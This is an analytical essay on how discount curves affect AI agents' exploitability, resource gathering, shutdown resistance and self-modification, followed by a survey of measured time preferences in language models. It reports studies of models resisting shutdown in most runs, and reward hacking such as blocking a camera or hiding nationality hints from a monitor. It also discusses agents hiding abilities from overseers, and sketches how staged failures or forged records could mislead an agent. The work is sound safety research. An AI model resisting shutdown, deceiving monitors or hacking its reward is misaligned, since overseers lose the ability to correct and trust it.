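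How much borrowers overestimate their self-control hardly matters. Someone who expects a β of 0.51 will sign the same contract as someone who expects a β of 1, because both think they will prefer the quick schedule. But Heidhues and Kőszegi find that underestimating one's self-control has no effect on the outcome. An AI agent may therefore be exploitable even if its model of its own future choices is nearly accurate, and it should err toward underestimating its self-control.

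The lender makes no profit, since it lends 3 and gets back 3. Rivals can't attract naive borrowers with the sophisticated borrower's contract, because naive borrowers will think it less generous. This doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv's theorem, because the borrower repays exactly what it received, so there is no Dutch book. The borrower still borrows too much and repays at the wrong times.

The contracts in this model are also exclusive, so the borrower cannot deal with another lender in period 1. In a three-period model, free refinancing would stop borrowers from paying more than they had expected. Heidhues and Kőszegi doubt that it would help as much over a longer time, because naive borrowers may keep putting off the search for a better loan or refinance with another contract of the same kind. They prefer a ban on large penalties for deferring small amounts, under which a slightly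 naive borrower would make only a slightly wrong choice.

In other markets, companies keep the profits from naive customers despite competition. Suppose an account costs a bank 20 to run and naive customers will pay 100 in fees they didn't expect. Full competition would push banks to offer a joining bonus of 80. But people who don't want the account would also join for the bonus and then avoid the fees. If avoiding them takes trouble worth 10, the bank can't offer a bonus much above 10, so it keeps about 70 from each naive customer. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this limit on upfront payments is common in retail finance. Software that makes opening accounts almost effortless would presumably lower the limit further.

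Rivals also have little reason to warn these customers. An honest bank would have to charge 20 for the account, so a customer who learns about the hidden fees is better off staying with the first bank, collecting the bonus of 10 and taking the trouble to avoid the fees. Laibson calls this the curse of education, because teaching customers about the fees makes them unprofitable.

### Whether it is irrational to be open to a pump

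Callender's *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023) says that economists came to treat exponential discounting as the rational standard largely because agents who discount differently could be exploited. Strotz had shown that any other discount curve measured from the present can reverse an agent's preferences as time passes. Someone could in principle profit from the reversal, and it seems irrational to have preferences that lead you to pay for something you could have kept for free.

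Gustafsson defends money-pump arguments against many objections, but his conditions exclude the naive agent in the two-trade example. He requires the victim to know the whole set-up in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. The naive agent doesn't know what it will choose on Tuesday, and the trader does. The sophisticated agent that pays to keep a trader away does know the set-up, but Gustafsson also holds preferences constant, and a sliding discounter's preferences change between Monday and Tuesday.

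Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, calls the link between exploitation and irrationality "very tenuous". A hyperbolic discounter loses money only to someone who knows she will change her mind and at what prices. Such people are rare, and she may reasonably assume she won't meet one. Callender also asks why a person should honour preferences formed years earlier, before their tastes and circumstances changed. Miller and Yampolskiy similarly compare an agent at two times to two people who disagree, neither of whom needs to be irrational.

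This comparison is less convincing in the money-pump example. Two people who disagree usually want different outcomes, but here the agent would, on both days, have preferred the 16 without the fees. Each of its choices is reasonable on its own, but together they leave it worse off by its own standards on either day. That is a good reason not to build such an agent, whether or not its preferences are irrational.

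An agent could also avoid exploitation by making a plan on Monday and following it on Tuesday regardless of what it then prefers. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that acting against one's own preference at the moment of choice is itself irrational, and that an agent who changes the preference to fit the plan concedes that the original preferences were at fault. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness. Engineers can design software that follows its plans without settling this dispute.

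In *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene agrees with Callender that non-exponential discounting is permissible if discounting for time is permissible at all. But Greene thinks the right rate is zero. An agent with a zero rate is also safe from this kind of pump, because its rate is constant.

Callender's practical point, that few traders know a person's discount curve, is much weaker for AI agents. A trader with access to the same model could offer it thousands of test choices and find the exact price at which its choice switches. The trader could then use the result against every copy of the model, while a bank trying to exploit a human customer has to guess from averages.

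### Agents that are unsure of the hazard

An agent whose discount rate declines because it doesn't know the hazard rate is safe from the two-trade pump. On Tuesday it values the 30 at 20, so it won't pay to swap back to 16. A trader can still try to change what the agent believes. The attacks described below are inferred from the model's mathematics, not from recorded cases.

Suppose the trader sets up a similar payment that the agent thinks has the same hazard rate, and makes it fail at once. In the gamma model, an immediate failure adds 1 to α. The agent's belief on Tuesday changes from Gamma(1, 2) to Gamma(2, 2), and the chance that Wednesday's payment survives falls from 2/3 to (2/3)², or 44%. The 30 is now worth 13.3, so the agent will pay up to 2.7 to swap it for 16, which is more than the sliding agent would pay on the same day.

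The trick works less well on an agent with more experience. After a year without losses, the same staged failure would lower the value of the 30 by less than 0.1, and the agent would keep it. New agents are therefore the easiest to mislead, along with agents that have just returned to their original beliefs after moving to an unfamiliar environment. An agent certain of its hazard rate would ignore staged failures, but it would also ignore real warnings.

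A trader can also make the future look too safe. A new agent with the curve 1/(1+t) will pay at most 9.9 for a promise of 1,000 in 100 days. If the trader uses a forged record to convince it that such promises have already survived for 99 days, it will pay up to 500 for the same promise.

The trader may be able to exploit the agent without a forgery. Suppose the agent buys the promise on day 0 and treats each day without bad news as evidence that the hazard is low. By day 50 it values the promise at about 505 and may be eager to buy more. But a swindler's promise also looks sound until the payment is due. The agent should raise its valuation only when the absence of bad news is real evidence, such as when other payments from the same seller have arrived on time.

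Ambiguity aversion can make an agent exploitable in a different way. Ambiguity-averse agents, including many people, prefer a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one whose chance they don't know. An agent that simply averages over possible hazard rates doesn't have this preference, but a designer might add it in the hope of making the agent safer. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions such agents will give up something they could have kept for free and gain nothing in return. Unlike earlier arguments, theirs doesn't rely on the disputed assumption that rational agents expect to choose rationally even after they have made an irrational choice.

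Very distant promises attract swindlers because nobody can check them in time. An agent that thinks discount rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely values a million dollars in 200 years at about $67,700 today. Even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the seller is honest, it will pay $677, twice what an agent with a constant 4% rate would pay if the million dollars were guaranteed. If the seller promises a billion dollars instead, the agent will pay a thousand times as much unless its trust in the seller falls in proportion.

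A hyperbolic discounter has the same weakness, since it also gives the distant future a lot of weight. The agent can protect itself without raising its discount rate by demanding security for the payment, or by favouring projects whose progress it can inspect along the way, such as a flood barrier.

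## How patience affects shutdown, resource gathering and self-modification

Giving weight to the distant future exposes an agent to swindlers. Even without outside influence, an agent that cares about rewards centuries away has a reason to gather resources now and to make sure it is still running later. The strength of these reasons depends mainly on how much it discounts the most distant rewards.

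### How much of the value lies far away

Two hypothetical agents both value a steady output of 1 unit a year and start with a discount rate of 5%. One discounts exponentially and the other uses the hyperbolic discount factor 1/(1+0.05t). The table gives the present value of the output from each period.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 to 200 | 12.1 | 39.8 |
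| 200 to 10,000 | 0.0009 | 76.4 |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 92.1 |

Hyperbolic discounting is short-sighted only about the near term, despite its reputation. The two agents value the first decade almost equally, but the output from year 200 to year 10,000 is worth about 0.0009 to the exponential agent and about 76 to the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic agent values that later output more than the output of the first 200 years. The exponential agent's total cannot exceed 20, while the hyperbolic agent's total up to year T is 20 ln(1+0.05T), which has no upper limit.

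Suppose each agent can spend the first decade gathering resources instead of producing anything, and that this raises its output in every later year. The exponential agent will do so only if the increase is at least 65%. The hyperbolic agent, if it plans as far as year 10,000, needs an increase of only 7%. If every further decade of gathering added another 10% to output, the hyperbolic agent would plan to keep gathering until about a century before year 10,000, while the exponential agent would never start.

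An agent that discounts exponentially may still gather resources. An increase of 65% per decade is growth of 5% a year, so the agent will gather resources if they grow faster than its discount rate. And if an agent gives up nothing by gathering resources, it has a reason to do so as long as it cares at all about later rewards.

The same arithmetic applies to avoiding shutdown. To prevent a shutdown in year 200, the exponential agent would give up 0.0009 units today, or about eight hours of output. The hyperbolic agent would give up everything it could produce in the first 200 years, worth 48 units today, to keep producing from then until year 10,000.

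### When a patient agent would accept shutdown

These figures assume that the agent cares only about its output and that the output ends when the agent does. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates two claims that people often confuse: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, and that the agent will therefore pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system with several goals might likewise choose not to gather resources that would be useful to it. But the more the agent stands to gain in the distant future, the more weight its other goals need to have to restrain it.

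Greater patience makes an agent that is indifferent to people's goals more likely to resist shutdown, but it can make an agent that shares those goals more willing to accept it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent continues. Suppose an agent shares people's goals, and shutting down would pause its work for a year while engineers check it. If continuing has a chance p of destroying all future output, the exponential agent should accept the pause when p is above 4.9%, because a year's output is about a twentieth of its total. The hyperbolic agent values later output more, so it should accept when p is above 0.8%.

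How much an agent loses by shutting down also depends on whether anyone will continue its work. An agent that wants a disease cured in 300 years loses little if a better system will take over.

Shutdown experiments so far provide little evidence about patience. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 managed to continue in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The task was short, so a model could try to finish it without giving any weight to the distant future. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers explained how to comply or told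 them that a more capable system would replace them.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that patience and ease of shutdown pull against each other. The theorem describes each possible life of an agent by how far it achieves its goals at each step. For example, (6, 2, shutdown) is a life in which the agent achieves 6 units, then 2, and then shuts down because someone has pressed its shutdown button. The theorem has five conditions:

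- Option Set Independence: the agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two lives with the same achievements at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equal, so that the slightest improvement to either would tip the balance.
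- Patience: the agent will give up e units at an earlier step to gain ke units at a later one, and it will refuse an extra e units earlier if they cost le units later.

The proof compares four lives. In N, the agent runs without interruption. S is the same until the later step, when the agent shuts down. N⁺ is N with e units fewer at the earlier step and ke more at the later one, and N⁻ is N with e units more at the earlier step and le fewer at the later one. By Patience, the agent prefers N⁺ to N and N to N⁻. By Completeness, it must rank N against S. If it ranks N at least as high as S, then by Transitivity it prefers N⁺ to S, so it will give up e units at the earlier step to avoid the later shutdown. If it ranks S at least as high as N, then by Transitivity it prefers S to N⁻, so it will give up e units at the earlier step to cause the shutdown.

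How much the agent will sacrifice depends on its discount curve. If it gives the later step a weight of D relative to the earlier one, it will give up as much as D times the later gain. For a gain of 100 units a century away, the limit is 0.7 units for the exponential agent at 5%, 17 for the hyperbolic agent and 100 for an agent that doesn't discount.

Thornley gives the example of an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. But then it will also give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 at the second. This requires very little patience, since even an agent with the steep discount curve 1/(1+t) values 101 facts at the second step as much as 50.5 at the first.

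Engineers could try to train an aversion to interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts they could be confident that this had worked, because an agent can interfere in many ways, such as by misleading its overseers, making threats or building a decoy button. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it saw in training, and a patient agent would be willing to give up a lot in the short term to find others.

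Another option is to make the agent impatient. Thornley considers this promising but points out that less patient agents are generally less useful, and that even slightly patient ones will give up something to affect the shutdown button. The approach works only if interfering always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. Exponential discounting at least limits that amount. An agent that produces at most 1 unit a year and discounts at 5% will never give up more than 20 units to stay in operation. No loss is large enough to be sure of deterring an agent that discounts hyperbolically and has no final date.

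### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to drop Completeness by training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. "Preference" here means reliable choice. The agent picks at random between a short life and a long one, and no improvement to either makes the agent choose it reliably.

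In practice, an agent chooses between actions that change how likely it is to survive for different lengths of time. Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips and which can allow or resist shutdown. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step.

| Length of life | Allow: chance | Allow: paperclips | Resist: chance | Resist: paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
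| One step | 90% | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Two steps | 10% | 3 | 90% | 2 |
| Average | | 1.2 | | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length of life and allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip in both cases. This reasoning also relies on the principle that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, someone who likes every flavour on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally has no reason to bribe the seller to rig it.

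The discount curve makes no difference in this example, because resisting loses a paperclip at the first step and gains nothing later for either length of life. Thornley's agent can therefore be as patient as its designers like without becoming more willing to resist. But the argument only holds if resisting loses the agent something and brings no compensating benefit in a life of the same length. An agent might still evade shutdown by seizing servers if those servers also sped up its work. The proposal also doesn't stop an agent from gathering resources, since a life with more resources can be better than another of the same length.

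To train such agents, engineers lower the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. Thorstad reports that in 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with small agents that collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button makes the game longer. The agents chose the length of their games almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

Thorstad objects that an agent can do well on this measure while giving up a great deal. If a longer game would let an agent collect a thousand times as many coins, an ordinary agent would always extend it, while a neutral agent would do so only half the time. Thornley expects deployed agents to behave less randomly, acting as if they were certain that they couldn't affect when they shut down. They would plan sensibly for every possible shutdown time, but wouldn't give up anything to keep running longer.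 The objection still matters for work that takes decades, because much of its value may depend on the agent staying in operation.

### Agents that rewrite their own discount curve

A designer who chooses a discount curve also has to consider whether the agent will keep it. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that agents would usually protect their goals from change, since an agent with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. But Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent with a sliding hyperbolic curve can serve its present goals by changing the curve its later selves will use, because those selves would otherwise disagree with its present plans, much as other agents might.

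The change they suggest, from 1/(1+t) to 1/(1+t+m), keeps measuring the curve from the day of the modification. After m days, the weight of a reward t days away, relative to one received now, is

(1+m)/(1+m+t)

which is a hyperbola that flattens as m grows. A reward loses half its weight after a delay of 1+m days, so each day that passes adds a day to that delay.

| Time since the modification | Delay that halves a reward's weight | Weight of a reward one year away |
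|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 0.003 |
| 30 days | 31 days | 0.08 |
| 1 year | 366 days | 0.50 |
| 10 years | about 10 years | 0.91 |

Without the modification, the agent would stay on the first row forever. So an agent that hardly cares about next year has a reason to turn itself into one that cares about next year nearly as much as today. On the day of the modification, it already gives days 365 and 366 almost equal weight. It modifies itself so that its later self will do the same when day 365 comes, not because it values patience.

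The modification can also make an agent act on plans that it would otherwise keep postponing. Suppose an agent loses 10 units on the day it begins taking control of some extra computers and gains 200 units nine days later. With the curve 1/(1+t), beginning today is worth −10 + 200/10 = 10, while beginning in two days is worth −10/3 + 200/12 = 13.3, the highest value for any starting day. A naive sliding agent will plan to begin in two days, make the same plan again the next day, and never begin. If it fixes its weights today, it will begin in two days as planned.

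Fixed weights also make shutdown harder over time. For the agent with the curve 1/(1+0.05t), with t measured from its starting date, staying in operation until year 10,000 is worth 124 units of current output at the start and 531 after a century. For the exponential agent, it is worth about 20 throughout.

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an advanced agent might not make the change. Its designers may have blocked it, or the agent may dislike altering its own goals. It may be able to restrict its later choices in another way, such as by limiting what its later self knows. It may also wait because it has more urgent things to do or doesn't want people to find out that it can modify itself. Finally, clocks run at different rates near a black hole or at very high speeds, so an agent that expects to travel may have no single measure of elapsed time.

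Waiting only delays the change, and an agent that hides its abilities from its overseers is a worse problem than one with inconsistent preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy advise designers to choose time-consistent preferences from the start, which removes this motive for self-modification. But the modified discount curve is also time-consistent, and it makes an agent ever more patient. Designers who also want an agent to remain easy to shut down have to decide how patient it should become.

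### Training agents to be short-sighted

Some researchers would rather remove the incentive for long-term planning altogether. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. This is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap. The paper's method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which is the same as setting γ to 0. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent can therefore learn long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

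Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
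- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. The data made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. Under ordinary training the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to notice. The MONA model didn't, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.
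- A simple agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Under ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

Losing reward under MONA is a drawback only if that reward was worth having. In the programming task, the programs with lower scores were better, and in the loan task the extra accuracy came from information the model wasn't supposed to use. But MONA would also prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 Go match, which the program AlphaGo played and which baffled experts but later proved brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and they note that it can't prevent reward hacking within a single step.

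The overseer's judgement also must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden hints returned. In the original box-pushing experiment, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced perfect approval with a judgement learned from examples. The best agent still never hacked the reward, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained these agents for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, so much of the loss may come from too little training.

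MONA can also let the agent look a few steps ahead, with a strict cut-off after that. This differs from a low γ, because discounting never reduces a reward's weight to exactly zero. With γ at 0.9, a reward 100 steps away still outweighs an immediate one if it is more than about 38,000 times as large. With the curve 1/(1+t), it only has to be more than 101 times as large. A declining rate is therefore a poor way to make an agent ignore distant rewards, however high it is at first.

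### Why the training discount may not become the model's goal

γ determines which behaviour training reinforces. It doesn't directly determine what the trained model will pursue. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive, and that a model may still carry out long-term schemes if it has acquired a tendency to do so in some other way. Language models show how little a short training objective can restrict behaviour. In the first stage of training they learn to predict one word or piece of a word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

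The trained model may also learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, in places with plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then destroyed the forest in new environments.

A model trained only on near-term rewards could easily discount distant ones in a way its developers didn't intend. Exponential and hyperbolic discount curves that start at the same rate barely differ over the first year, even if they are far apart after two centuries. If every reward in training arrives within a year, almost no choice in training would distinguish the curves, so training can't determine which one the model will apply to distant rewards, if it applies either.

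Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar make a formal argument about shutdown that relies on the same kind of gap. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. For every such reward function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, another fits the training equally well but gives the shutdown state's reward to a state the agent can keep returning to. An agent with this second reward function will avoid shutdown if the discount factor γ is high enough.

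In a simple case, shutdown gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while another state gives 1 at every step but takes five steps without reward to reach. An agent with discount factor γ will avoid shutdown if γ⁵ is above 0.5, which means γ above about 0.87. An agent that discounts hyperbolically and has no final date will always avoid it, because a permanent advantage, however small, eventually outweighs any initial loss.

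Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because albino snakes never came up in training. This is a good objection where training includes many similar cases, as it can for shutdown requests. It is weaker for rewards centuries away, since no training run lasts long enough to include the real consequences. A model might learn views about the distant future from text, but those views may have little to do with the γ its engineers chose.

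## How language models trade sooner against later

Researchers study how a trained language model weighs the near future against the distant one by giving it choices. They may ask the model which of two payments it would prefer, ask it to choose for a user, or have it make repeated decisions during a long task. These methods often give different results, even for the same model.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

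The newest experiments, from September 2026, test how models behave over many steps. In a study at Stanford University, psychologists offered children a treat now or a better one if they waited. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, gave a version of this test to agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google. Once per simulated minute, for about 20 minutes, each agent had to answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2.

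Across 19,200 runs, 76% of the agents waited to the end, 12.5% ate at the first opportunity, and about 12% waited at first but ate later. Discounting can't explain this last group, because the reward for waiting gets closer every minute while the reward for eating stays the same. An agent willing to wait 20 minutes should be even more willing to wait 10, whether it discounts exponentially or reapplies a hyperbolic curve each minute.

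Much of the agents' impatience came from role-play instructions. Manakina and colleagues told most of the agents to act as a child, an adult or an older person, and to crave sweets, like them or feel neutral about them. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult, and 97% lower for agents told to feel neutral about sweets than for those told to crave them. When the researchers left out both instructions, nearly all the agents waited.

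Agents that couldn't see what others were doing had 22% lower odds of eating than agents that could. Requiring agents to question themselves before each answer raised their odds of eating by 42% compared with leaving the questions optional, although the researchers had expected the requirement to make agents wait more reliably.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov (2026) analysed 13,780 explanations from agents that claimed a reward early. Agents that gave in soonest tended to describe an impulse, while those that gave in later more often mentioned fatigue or weighed costs against benefits. Longer explanations were more likely to contradict themselves, with reasons both to wait and to take the reward. A language model has no obvious way to get tired during a short series of prompts, so the mentions of fatigue may reflect how people write about waiting. If so,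 these explanations are weak evidence of what caused the agents' choices.

The marshmallow test is also a poor measure of the discount rate. Any agent with a constant rate below about 3.5% per simulated minute should wait, and the model doesn't have to sit through the delay. The test better measures whether an agent sticks to a plan when it has many chances to abandon it.

### Choosing for a user

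*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) tested the financial advice of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A user asked whether to take some money now or a different sum after a delay of between one hour and ten years. The model had to reply in a few words, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Averaged over the delays, the later payment had to be about 2.7 times the immediate one before the model recommended waiting. A constant discount rate of 5% a year would give an average of only 1.09, whereas an average of 2.7 implies a rate of more than 50%.

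Models that can explain their choices seem far more patient. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half the trials, and looked for the yearly interest rate that best fitted the choices. The table shows results for seven of the models. A reliability of 1 means that a single rate accounts for every choice.

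| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
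| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |

The 16 models' overall discount rates ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%. These look like the returns people can get on savings and investments, which suggests the models were reasoning as financial advisers. A model that turns down $103 in a year for $100 now may only be assuming the user could earn more elsewhere, so its choice may not reflect how much weight it gives to later events in general.

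The rates don't follow a hyperbola either. In 14 of the 16 models the rate was higher for one month than for one year, as a hyperbolic discounter's would be, but in 12 of them it was higher for five years than for one. Only Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell at every step. It once took $100 now over $105 in a month, and the reasons it gave included the small risk of never being paid and the trouble of keeping track of the payment for only $5 more. A fixed nuisance like this raises the yearly rate most for short delays. If avoiding it is worth $1, it adds about 12 percentage points to the yearly rate for a one-month delay, one point for a year and a fifth of a point for five years.

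A constant annual rate of 10.8%, plus a fixed cost of waiting equal to about 1.2% of the payment however long the delay, would reproduce Gemini 3 Pro's discount rates for one month and one year. It would give 13.2% for six months and 11.1% for five years, where the measured rates were 12.4% and 9.0%. Most of the decline in the model's rate could therefore come from the fixed cost, without any bias towards the present.

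Small changes to the question made little difference. When Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 different names, the choice of model still explained 98% of the variation in the rates. When told which interest rate the user wanted, the 15 models tested this way made the right choice 94% to 100% of the time, so a model's default rate matters mainly when nobody specifies one. But the default can change abruptly between versions. It doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, so measurements from one model are a poor guide to its successor.

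### What models say they prefer

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and money later. From the answers, they estimated k in the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+kt), where t is the delay in days. People typically have a k of about 0.013, which halves the value of a payment after 77 days. The models' k was three to eight times lower, so they discounted later payments less than people do.

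By this measure the models are more patient than people, but their values of k still imply discount rates of roughly 47% to 95% over a one-year delay. The highest one-year rate that Fish and colleagues measured was 12%. The two studies used different models, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between the models. The range of payments may also matter. Fish and colleagues offered at most $120 for a year's wait, so their test couldn't have detected a one-year rate of 50%.

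Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) more biased towards the present, but made one with 8 billion unusually patient. They concluded that the models' time preferences are unstable across contexts.

A second test offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, the six-month payment was the right choice however patient the model was, because only that payment would arrive in time. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini chose it in 95% to 100% of cases, although the smaller Claude models used a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, chose the payment that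 would arrive too late about half the time, because it was responding to the order of the options. Without a deadline, the same model's preference had stayed stable when the researchers swapped the options, so a test of consistency alone would have missed the problem.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested another version of Qwen3-4B, varying both the delay and the extra payment for waiting. This version behaved even more strangely, requiring less compensation for longer delays. The larger Qwen3-8B required more, as ordinary discounting implies, although it discounted very little over short delays. Both models reasoned before answering. In separate tests, reasoning made models' choices fit the standard axioms of rational choice better, so a model can do well on those axioms and still handle delay badly.

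*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tests how far a prompt can shift a model's choices. Twelve models saw a list of eight choices between a smaller sum sooner and 20 cents in four weeks, and each gave the number of the first choice where it would wait. They did this twice, once when told to be future-oriented and once when told to be present-oriented. The discount factor implied by their answers could differ by at most 0.33 between the two instructions, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

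DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient when the prompt described a national disaster. Both reason before answering, while most of the other models had to give a number straight away. The others may have been able to adopt a different attitude to time but misunderstood the list, which is easy to do. Some gave the same number on every trial, while GPT-4o's answers to the same question varied widely. The user's country made no difference to any model.

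### Whether a hyperbolic curve means patience

The best-known claim about discounting in language models comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They had models choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely and an exponential curve fitted them badly. The hyperbola fitted larger models better, though the main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

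Mazeika and colleagues called this result highly significant because they took it to imply that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". Whether it does depends on the value of k as well as the shape of the curve. A model that discounts by 1/(1+0.1t), with t in months, values $1,000 in five years at $143. An exponential discounter with a rate of 5% a year, compounded continuously, values it at $779. The hyperbolic model would value future money less than the exponential discounter at any delay up to 95 years, and the experiment covered only five. It would place more weight on the distant future, which could make an AI agent harder to shut down, only if the same curve continued far beyond the delays that anyone has tested.

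Fish and colleagues and Mazyaki and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, with different results. In the study by Fish and colleagues, its one-month discount rate was about twice its one-year rate, but the rate then stayed almost level up to five years. A hyperbola that matched its 5.7% rate at one year would give 5.9% at one month and 5.1% at five years, so it fits neither the short-term nor the long-term rate. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, its answers were too scattered to show any consistent time preference. A single discount curve can't easily account for all three results.

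Hyperbolic answers may come from the difficulty of the question. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) tested this idea on people in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*. They asked about delayed payments, and also about immediate payments that shrink several times, such as $50 that shrinks by 4% twelve times. The right answer in that example is $30.64, and there is no delay. Yet people's answers followed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern as their answers about delayed payments. They took off too much when the money shrank once or twice and far too little when it shrank many times.

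People who were less sure of their answers, or who answered repeated questions differently, also produced more hyperbolic curves. Enke and colleagues attribute about 85% of the fall in people's impatience to errors of this kind. The researchers did find some real present bias, since people became more patient when both payments were moved into the future by the same amount, and errors didn't explain that change. They recommend this comparison for measuring present bias, because the shape of a curve can exaggerate it.

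Language models might make similar errors, especially in a test like that of Mazeika and colleagues, which allows only "A" or "B" and leaves no room to calculate. The main evidence against this explanation is that the hyperbola fitted larger models better, although larger models should make fewer mistakes. But larger models may also be better at imitating how people choose. If difficulty is the cause, a model should also give hyperbolic answers to the shrinking-money question. If the model has a real preference for earlier payments, or has learned to imitate people's choices about delay in particular, its answer should be close to $30.64.

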